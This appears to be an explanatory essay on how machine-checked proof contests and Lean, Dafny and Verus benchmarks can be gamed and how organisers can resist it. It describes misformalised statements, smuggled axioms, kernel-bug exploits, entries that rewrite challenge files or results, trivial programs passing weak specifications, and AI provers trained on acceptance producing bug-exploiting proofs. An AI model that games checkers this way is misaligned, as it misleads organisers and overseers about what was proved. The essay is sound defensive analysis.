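# How machine-checked proof contests can be gamed, and how to design one that resists it

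## What a machine-checked result establishes

In a machine-checked proof contest, a computer program decides whether each entry is correct. The organiser publishes mathematical claims, or descriptions of what a piece of software must do, and entrants submit proofs. No referee has to read the proofs, so length is no obstacle. This matters more than it did a few years ago. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that autoformalization, in which an AI system turns a written proof into a checkable one, became practical in 2026. One of his examples is Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines of code generated in 11 days, too many for anyone to read in full. The organiser has to rely instead on the program's verdict, which is very strong evidence for a quite narrow claim.

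### Statement, proof, kernel, axiom

A formal proof spells out an argument down to the basic rules of logic. The steps are usually far too many to check by hand, so mathematicians use a proof assistant: software with a formal language for writing claims and arguments, and a built-in checker for the arguments. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are proof assistants, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Here is a complete Lean theorem with the definition it needs, from the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, a program that judges contest entries:

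```
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The top line defines `large` as the natural number 38. In the line below it, `large_lt` is only a name. The text after the colon, `37 < large`, is the formal statement, and the text after `:=` is the proof.

Strictly, `by decide` is a tactic, an instruction for building a proof. Lean carries it out and produces a proof object, an expression that records the whole argument. For the similar theorem 2 + 2 = 4, the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* show that `by decide` builds the object `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`, which roughly means "evaluate the claim and you will get `true`". The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, performs that evaluation and accepts or rejects the object. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that Lean's soundness does not depend on the tactics, because the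 kernel checks the finished object. A buggy tactic may build a bad proof, but the kernel should then reject it.

The formal statement gets no such scrutiny and only has to be well-formed. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will compile, but Lean does not flag the statement itself.

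An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics rests on at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes them as standard and benign. Any file can declare more axioms. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which it treats internally as an axiom. A contest organiser uses `sorry` to mark the gaps that entrants must fill in. In the challenge version of the two lines above, it replaces both `38` and `by decide`.

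Some proof assistants don't keep a proof object. Isabelle follows an older tradition, which Paulson (2026) describes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. In this tradition, theorems form a protected data type and only the rules of inference can create one, so there is no need to store the proof. Lean's stored proof objects are more convenient for an organiser who wants to recheck an entry later, on another machine and with a different checker, though Paulson doubts that they are worth the considerable memory they use.

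### Verifiers that rely on a solver

Proofs about programs often use a different kind of tool. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes a specification next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. The course notes *Lecture 25* work through a method named `Triple`, which takes an integer q and should return three times q. Its `requires` line lets the method assume that q is greater than 3, and its `ensures` line requires the result to equal 3q. If q is below 5, the code returns the constant 12. Otherwise it doubles q and then adds q.

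Dafny works backwards from the `ensures` line to find the condition on q under which the code delivers the right result. Here that condition is

(q < 5 → 12 = 3q) and (q ≥ 5 → 2q + q = 3q).

Dafny then negates the claim and uses an SMT solver named Z3 to check whether some integer q satisfies 3 < q and violates the condition. The branch that returns 12 is correct because the only integer above 3 and below 5 is 4, and 3 × 4 is 12. So no such q exists, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and Dafny reports that the method is correct. If the programmer had written `requires 2 < q`, q = 3 would have been a counterexample, since the method returns 12 where it should return 9. The solver can also run out of time on a hard question, which leaves the claim neither proved nor refuted.

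Verus does much the same for Rust programs. It generates formulas from the code and its specification, and Z3 checks them, as Verus' *SMT solving and automation* explains.

When Dafny reports success, a solver has searched for a counterexample and reported that none exists. No small kernel checks a proof afterwards, so the trusted base includes the whole solver and the translation that produced its question. In *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language* (2026), Gladshtein and Dafny's creator, Leino, describe a translation of this kind using B3, a new intermediate language that sits between a verifier and its solver. They divide it into three stages: from source program to B3, from B3 to logical conditions, and from those conditions to the solver's input format. They proved the middle stage correct, but the other two remain unverified.

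### Contests that a checker can score

The most familiar kind of machine-checked proof contest is the theorem-proving leaderboard. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard ranks AI systems by how many hard problems they have solved, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and a competition-programming problem where the theorem is about a program's correctness. Verified-programming tasks can also stand alone. In these, the entrant writes code, or the annotations a verifier needs, until Dafny or Verus reports success.

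A proof bounty offers money for resolving a single problem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, cites a $1000 prize problem of Paul Erdős that Alexeev and Mixon resolved with a Lean proof written by ChatGPT. The AIMO competitions, for which Lean's developers built Comparator, also offer prizes. In solver competitions, the entrant is a program that answers logical questions, and the organiser has to decide whether to believe its answers.

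Training is also a contest of this kind, even if nobody intends it as one. A developer can have a model write Lean proofs and reward it whenever the checker accepts one. Contributors to Lean's discussion forum start from this set-up (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The model then repeats the contest many thousands of times, and its weights shift towards whatever the checker accepts.

### One entry, five steps

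*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks, divides the route from problem to score into five steps. To illustrate them with the two-line theorem, suppose the organiser wants entrants to find a prime number greater than 37.

1. **Informal problem.** "Find a prime greater than 37." This one is in order. Others are ambiguous or false before anyone formalises them.
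2. **Formal statement.** The organiser writes the challenge file, with `37 < large` as the thing to be proved, and forgets to require that `large` be prime. The file compiles.
3. **Entry.** A contestant submits 38, with the proof `by decide`.
4. **Checker.** The kernel accepts the proof.
5. **Reported score.** The leaderboard credits the contestant with a prime greater than 37.

Only step 4 provides certainty, and what it establishes is that 37 < 38. The kernel can't detect that the word "prime" was lost at step 2, and it can't control what somebody publishes at step 5. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the kernel the trust boundary, and everything on either side of it needs some other form of checking.

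The gap at step 5 is easy to underestimate. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a large share of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" will assume that Lean checked the proof of the conjecture.

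Acceptance also does not show that any prose argument submitted with an entry is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean counterpart and finds that the two do not correspond. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until the code compiles. This does no harm if the contest is only about whether the theorem is true, but if the prize is for the written proof, somebody still has to read that proof to check it.

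### Four ways to be misled

An accepted result can go wrong at several points in the pipeline. Step 4 gives certainty only about the formal statement, so that statement has to match the intended problem. That certainty is relative to the axioms in use and depends on the checker working correctly. The result helps the organiser only if the checker ran on the organiser's own statement and its verdict reached the scoreboard unaltered.

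The statement being proved can be wrong, as in the example of the missing word "prime". In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misworded Goldbach's conjecture so that the pair (3, 3) satisfied it for every even number from 6 up, and the proof passed all six kernel checks.

*Added assumption.* An entrant could set `large` to 5, declare `37 < 5` as an axiom, and cite the axiom as the proof. The kernel would correctly accept this because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Verus has an `assume` statement with a similar effect. According to Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*, the correctness of code that uses it depends on whatever the programmer assumed.

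With a faulty checker, the entrant adds nothing, and the kernel accepts `37 < 5` because of a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited such a bug in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The developers fixed it quickly. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean has shipped since October with four additional kernels, one of which, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. For verifiers such as Dafny, the equivalent failure is a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" when a counterexample exists.

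*Altered scoring.* Lean is a full programming language, and building a Lean file can run any code its author put there. Even if the kernel is flawless, an entry might rewrite the challenge file so that it requires a proof of `3 < large`, or write "solved" into the table of results. The documentation for Lean's Comparator warns organisers not to compile an entry before judging it, because the entry may have changed the challenge.

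### Gaming, error and malice

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a scored requirement without doing what the requirement was meant to measure. In an example from the Comparator documentation, an organiser wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks entrants to define a proposition, `ChallengeSolution`, and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The organiser expects entrants to define it as `True` or `False`. An entrant can instead define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one trivial step, because any proposition is equivalent to itself. The entry contains no bug and no extra axiom, but it doesn't show whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

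When someone makes an honest mistake while trying to prove the theorem, the kernel nearly always rejects the proof. A gamed entry, by contrast, is one that a person or training process arrived at because it passes. A checker may therefore catch every ordinary mistake for years and still offer little protection against gaming, so its record with careful human users is weak evidence of how it will perform in a contest.

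A contest can be gamed without intent. Before version 4.20 of Lean, a bug let a tactic named `apply?` report success for a theorem that had never passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model need not have understood the bug, since a reward for acceptance is enough to reinforce such a proof. The entrant is also not always at fault. An AI system named Aristotle proved the formal statement of Erdős problem 124 exactly as written, but a mistake had made that statement weaker than the version Erdős intended. The mistake came to light only through the trivial proof.

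The Lean Language Reference distinguishes between honest and malicious proof attempts. An honest attempt is meant to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and so may the tactics it uses, but it doesn't include code that clearly serves only to bypass the system, such as the option that turns off the kernel check. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The Reference recommends stricter checks for malicious authors than for honest ones, and reserves the strictest for cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards.

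The same page classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which is best read as a decision about precautions. A judge who knows a proof's human author can usually rule out deliberate trickery, but nobody can rule it out for unreviewed AI output. If the model's training rewarded getting proofs accepted, there is also a positive reason to expect shortcuts. Tao writes that a Lean "certificate" produced by AI without expert supervision can be worthless because of additional axioms, malicious metaprogramming (code that manipulates Lean itself) or subtle errors in the statement.

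Arguably, the evidence does not yet justify this much worry. Breitner, who built con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The `apply?` proofs do not clearly contradict him, since they may have been produced without any attempt to exploit a bug. For a contest organiser, though, the exception matters just as much, because an entrant who wants the prize can ask an agent to exploit bugs.

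## Mathematical statements that say the wrong thing

An entrant does not need a bug in Lean to game a contest if the organiser's formal statement is wrong. The kernel does not compare that statement with the original problem, so it will not catch a mistranslation. If the formal statement is weaker than the original problem, an entrant can win by proving less than the organiser intended. If it is stronger, it may be false, and then nobody can win. In *ProofVMM*, a scheme for grading Lean proofs, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) add that the two statements may be incomparable because the formal one is about different objects.

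### Zeros and junk values

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, whereas many textbook problems start at 1. The Xena Project's short version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false for this reason, since a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

Forgetting to exclude zero, which makes Fermat's theorem impossible to prove, can also make a problem trivial. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in the benchmark FormalMath. The problem describes a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a(d) with d dividing n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides a(n). The Lean version assumes the same condition for n = 0. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum for n = 0 is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore includes the claim that 0 = 1, from which an entrant can prove anything.

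Lean also requires every function to return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs for which mathematicians leave the result undefined. On the natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. These junk values don't make Lean inconsistent, because the library's theorems about subtraction and division include the conditions they need. But they do change the meaning of a statement whose author assumed those conditions without stating them. A challenge to find a real number x with 1/x = 0 has no solution in ordinary mathematics, but x = 0 solves it in Lean.

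In another FormalMath problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. On paper, M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version subtracts natural numbers, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, while M still contains 2. The claim that M is a proper subset of N is now false, and N is a proper subset of M instead. The answer to a third problem is 5, the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. Lean treats both fractions as whole-number division and rounds down, so 1/2 becomes 0, and n must be at least 9 for n/9 to be positive. In both cases, a reader who compares the formula with the textbook symbol by symbol will find no difference.

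### Contradictory, missing and dropped conditions

A statement is vacuous when it is true only because its hypotheses contradict each other and so can never all hold. An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained a 2011 Olympiad shortlist problem about an infinite word in the letters a and b. The word repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ. To express "minimal", the formal statement required that no number smaller than N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so Lean counts 0 as a period of every word. Since 0 is smaller than N, no word satisfies the hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines and concludes the theorem from it, without any combinatorics. The fix is to exclude only periods strictly between 0 and N.

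A missing condition is harder to classify. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group such omissions under errors that typically make a problem easier, but an omission does this only when the missing condition restricts what the entrant must find, rather than what the entrant is given.

A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is marked in red, there are at least 1991 red points. CombiBench's first version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so omitting this condition on the given points made the statement stronger than intended, and false. An exercise from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, is to show that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for at least one prime factor p of 312. The Lean version does not require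 p to be a prime factor of 312. An entrant can choose p = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity and is automatically normal. Because the missing condition applied to p, which the entrant chooses, omitting it made the exercise trivial.

A formal statement can omit a hypothesis and still be true. The leading example that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give of a missing hypothesis is an exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V. The entrant must prove that V has a subspace that shares only 0 with the null space of T and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version does not require V to be finite-dimensional, and the theorem holds without that requirement, although they write that it is needed. With the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space has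 both properties. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the textbook's. An organiser who added the hypothesis would change the problem's difficulty without fixing an error.

A formal statement that leaves out part of the question makes the problem easier. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of Olympiad-level problems, contain only the inequality, but a corrected version adds that equality holds exactly when the three sides are equal. Problem 6 of 1981 defines a function f step by step and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). Its miniF2F version asks only for the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1), so an entrant can score without finding f(4, 1981).

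A formal statement can also be less general than the intended claim. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a public campaign to multiply integers in fewer than about n log n steps. Its organisers had split the work into ten "missions", and the platform marked five of them "Proved". Three of the five establish the full claim, while the other two cover only fixed numerical grids or finite lookup tables.

Occasionally the source is already wrong. ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released, describes the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u are swapped in the formula. The Lean version repeats this error and also omits the definition u = y − 2x, so u can be any integer. For x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the formula becomes 0 = 1. Restoring the definition would still leave the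 statement false, because x and u would still be swapped.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Most of these examples come from Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Because other researchers have copied, ported and corrected these benchmarks, the audit covers 13 variants, with 10,318 problems in total. The auditors ran programs on each variant to detect risky patterns. For example, when a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is never 0 and reports the division if it fails.

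The programs reported 4,833 findings. The largest groups are 1,518 possible divisions by zero, 796 subtractions that may truncate, 540 uses of functions such as the square root outside their normal domain, and 538 integer divisions that may round. FormalMath, with 5,560 problems, accounts for 3,250 of the findings.

For a much smaller number, the auditors have a mechanical certificate that something is wrong. The paper's abstract and table give this number as 398, which matches the sum of the entries for the 13 variants, but one passage of the text gives 399. Half of the 398 are axioms declared inside ProverBench's problem files. Another 79 are counterexamples, concrete values for which a statement fails.

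Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates, so 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems do not show that nearly half the problems are defective. The benchmark variants overlap heavily. Seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F, and two of those seven contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test problems. One statement can also trigger several findings, and many findings are false alarms. When the auditors labelled 55 ProverBench findings by hand, 13 were false alarms, usually because a condition was present in a form that the program could not recognise. The other 42 were real problems.

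The counts are not a lower limit either. A program of this kind cannot detect that half of a question is missing or that two letters in a formula are swapped. The raw number of findings is a poor measure of quality, as two snapshots of the same miniF2F port show. The earlier snapshot has 79 findings, 13 of them certified. After the maintainer repaired statements, the total rose to 135, but only 6 were certified.

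Correcting faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable statements with certified faults from four datasets and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals could then solve some of them: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The broken statements had lowered scores by counting impossible problems in the total. In ProofNet#, the corrected successor to ProofNet, statements that had been too weak were strengthened, and pass rates fell for the provers that the auditors tested. The first experiment is small, and its 20 statements were chosen because they were broken, so it shows the direction of the error but not its size in any published score.

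The two errors can offset each other in a prover's score, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's statements are trivially easy and another 10% are false. A prover that can solve half of the sound problems scores 0.5 × 80% + 10% = 50%, the same as it would on a benchmark without errors. But a prover that can solve 90% of the sound problems scores only 82%, and one that can solve 10% scores 18%, so the gap between a strong and a weak entrant shrinks from 80 points to 64.

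A contest's rules can also make a false mis-statement easy to solve. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark states each conjecture in Lean and accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. This is sensible for open problems, since nobody knows in advance which side is true. But under such a rule, an entrant can also score by disproving a conjecture that was stated incorrectly. For example, an entrant given the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem could refute it with three zeros.

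### Erdős problem 124

Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 is the best-known case of an AI system solving an easier problem than the intended one. The problem starts with a few different whole numbers d, each at least 3, chosen so that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power of each number used at most once. For example, 20 = 9 + 3 + 1 + 7.

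The difficulty of the problem depends on whether 1, the zeroth power of each base, is allowed. If it is, the proof is short. Let x be any power of one of the bases. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than x are 1, d, d² and so on, and their sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So no power is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Brown's criterion then implies that every positive integer is a sum of the required kind. Without the 1s, the sum for each base is smaller by 1, and the argument fails. This harder version also needs the bases to have no common factor, since bases that are all even, for example, could never produce an odd number.

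In late November 2025 Aristotle, which Boris Alexeev had set to work on the problem, produced a Lean proof of the version with the 1s. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on Lean's discussion forum whether this was a big deal. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the AI had solved the easier of two versions. The harder one appears in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. In two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997, Erdős asked only the easier one. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős had simply miswritten the question, but called this speculation. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying more firmly that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis.

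Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify the case as misformalisation. If Bloom and Tao are right, the error predates the Lean code, which was close enough to a question Erdős had published. An organiser who compared the formal statement only with the 1997 text would have approved it. Checking the 1996 paper would have helped, as would being suspicious of a one-paragraph solution to a problem open for almost thirty years. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its library of formalised conjectures, now states the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle only with the one that allows the 1s.

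### Statements that rest on thousands of definitions

A judge who knows Lean can spot a stray zero in a two-line statement, but mistakes are harder to spot in statements of research mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, counted about 290 results with Lean code in the material OpenAI released in October 2026. In roughly 38 of them, or about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete, so the code stops at an intermediate result.

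When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had yet systematically compared the Lean statement with the paper's for many of the remaining papers. He has no reason to expect mismatches. But Benjamin Friedman complains in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, without saying that this depended on the statements matching.

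How much work the comparison takes depends on the definitions. A theorem about whole numbers uses concepts that Mathlib's human maintainers have already checked. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. A proposed Lean statement of it, submitted to Google DeepMind's library, requires more than 10,000 lines of additional code. A mistake in any definition there could change what the statement means without changing its final line.

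The classification of finite simple groups is a more extreme case. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formally verified proof. The theorem's statement is in an AI-generated library named Tau Ceti, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines of code from more than 900 files. Buzzard estimates that a reader would have to check the roughly 5,600 of those lines that contain the definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, and he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked their definitions in Tau Ceti.

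Buzzard regards the proof itself as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The argument has some merit, although it sounds circular. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, so that the real group was missing from the list, the theorem would be false and the kernel would accept no proof. But if a mistaken definition added a superfluous group to the list, or if the definition of "simple" excluded some groups that are simple, the theorem would be weaker and a proof would still go through. A successful proof therefore rules out errors that make a statement false, but not errors that make it easier to prove, which are the ones an entrant can exploit.

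### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes translation

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth solution of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI spent a further 17 hours formalising and verifying the argument in Lean, and that the result establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize formulation. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one, and make both a concrete and a very general argument in their October paper.

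The concrete argument concerns two estimates inside the proof. The first bounds the derivatives of an output function by those of an input function. In OpenAI's written version, controlling m derivatives of the output takes m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid, and the terms must shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. In the written proof, they shrink like the inverse third power of the distance from the origin, which is fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

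The second estimate limits how much the pressure contributes in a large region of the fluid. In the paper proof, the bound depends on only one measure of the velocity's size. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes, because the Lean proof uses a different argument here. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, since neither directly implies the other.

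None of this counts against the theorem, because the kernel checked a complete chain of reasoning from the axioms to the final statement. That reasoning holds even if a weaker estimate was enough at one step. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they expressly do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They have shown that the Lean code cannot be used to confirm every line of the written proof.

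They illustrate the distinction with a toy example in which the theorem is true but the written proof is wrong. The theorem is that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

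The final statement includes neither of the two Navier–Stokes estimates. A contest that pays for theorems would instead have to check whether the Lean theorem matches statements C and D, and any other challenge would need the same kind of check.

The general argument does apply to statements. Bastounis and colleagues claim that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". They imagine a textbook with an endless numbered list of polynomial equations, generated by a program, each with a parameter n and several unknowns. For a given equation, the textbook's author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

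The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such N, and the remark refers to a number that doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate. To know when to refuse, it must decide whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, implies that no program can decide this for every equation on the list. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, would fail. They then extend the result to ambiguities arbitrarily high in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them.

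Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the formal statement is correct either, because of junk values. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so N does not exist. But Mathlib's `sInf`, which gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. A translator who uses it gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

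The mathematics is sound, but the theorem concerns a translator that must be right about every possible text, while an organiser has to get only a limited number of statements right. Programmers can prove that a particular program stops even though the halting problem is undecidable, and the theorem likewise doesn't rule out settling whether N exists for a particular equation. If that proves too hard, the organiser can leave the problem out. This caution will exclude some good problems, but that does a contest little harm. The organiser can also avoid deciding whether N exists by stating the theorem as "for every N that is the smallest such n, the identity holds". By the standard of Bastounis and colleagues this is a different assertion, since the textbook's author took the existence of N for granted, but it makes the condition visible to entrants and judges. The theorem is not specific to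 AI, because a human translator who follows fixed rules is subject to the same limit.

The practical evidence in the paper is more worrying for an organiser than the theorem. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with some 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Lean users soon found serious problems. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one formalised statement there without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had apparently proved only what Mathlib already contained and had failed on everything else. Besides compiling the code, the project checked the statements for faithfulness, but this check was done mainly by other AI systems, which let these statements through.

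## Program specifications that wrong programs satisfy

Entrants in verified-software contests often write both the program and the proof. If several programs satisfy the specification, an entrant can pick whichever is easiest to prove correct, which may be one that does almost nothing. An organiser will not notice this problem by checking the specification against the intended program, which also satisfies it.

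### Repairing a sorting specification

A specification like the earlier one for `Triple` has a precondition (`requires`), which restricts the input, and a postcondition (`ensures`), which restricts the result. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) classifies specifications by how many outputs the postcondition allows. For inputs that meet the precondition, a specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every input, weak if it allows more than one for some input, and infeasible if it allows none for some input. It is vacuous if no input meets the precondition.

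Suppose an organiser wants a program that sorts a list of integers, and writes this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

The postcondition requires only that the output `r` be in ascending order. An entrant can submit the one-line program `r := [];`, and Dafny reports success because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The postcondition does not relate `r` to the input `a`, so a program that ignores `a` can satisfy it.

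The organiser might add `|r| == |a|`, which makes the output as long as the input. This excludes the empty list, but a program that returns the right number of zeros still passes. Requiring `r` and `a` to contain the same values excludes the zeros, but a program could still turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 1, 3], which has the right length, order and values but the wrong number of each. Adding `multiset(r) == multiset(a)` excludes this program, because it requires every value to occur equally often in both lists. It also makes the two previous additions redundant. Together with the ascending order, it leaves exactly one possible output for each input, so the specification is now strong.

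If the verifier only checks what holds when a program returns, a program that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, so the organiser must also require termination. Dafny normally does this automatically. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a benchmark built from Rust programs translated into Lean, in which every postcondition includes termination. Even for the postcondition `True`, which every result satisfies, the entrant must prove that the program stops and that it never fails, for example by dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.

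The precondition can still undo all of this. Suppose the organiser wants to restrict the task to non-empty lists without repeated values:

```
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] != a[j]
```

The second line should apply only when `i` and `j` differ. It currently also requires `a[0] != a[0]`, so no non-empty list meets the precondition. The specification is vacuous for those lists, so a program can return anything for them, and `r := [];` passes again despite the multiset clause. Replacing the condition on the indices with `0 <= i < j < |a|` fixes this. The organiser can confirm the fix by checking that a concrete input, such as `[2, 1]`, meets the precondition.

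A specification can be strong in this sense and still be wrong. The postcondition `r == []` is perfectly strong, since it allows only one output, but it is useless for sorting. A weak specification is the right one if, for example, an organiser wants customer records sorted by surname and doesn't care which of two Smiths comes first.

### Weak specifications in existing benchmarks

Silva and colleagues applied their classification to 3,910 Dafny methods from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) have weak specifications. For each of these, they give a second program that also verifies and an input on which the two programs give different results. The 85% figure overstates the problem because most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, whose developers had a language model write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. In the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, 51 of 218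 specifications (23%) are weak.

The benchmarks' own labels are a bigger worry. Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong are in fact weak. One of these methods should compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, so the program `result := 0` verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462, but this program returns 0. Human labelling was more reliable, but people still labelled 19 specifications in Dafny-Synthesis as strong that Silva and colleagues showed to be weak.

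Language models make similar mistakes when they write specifications themselves. In a task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the two numbers in each pair should have no common factor, but a model's postcondition only required that they not both be even, so it accepts (3, 6). In another task, the models omitted the precondition that almost all of the given rectangles share a common point. Without it, even a correct program cannot be proved correct, so the omission does not help an entrant cheat. A third kind of error is a postcondition so strict that it rejects correct solutions. Entrants will complain about the last two kinds of error, but someone who benefits from a weak postcondition has no reason to report it.

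### Specifications that contain the answer

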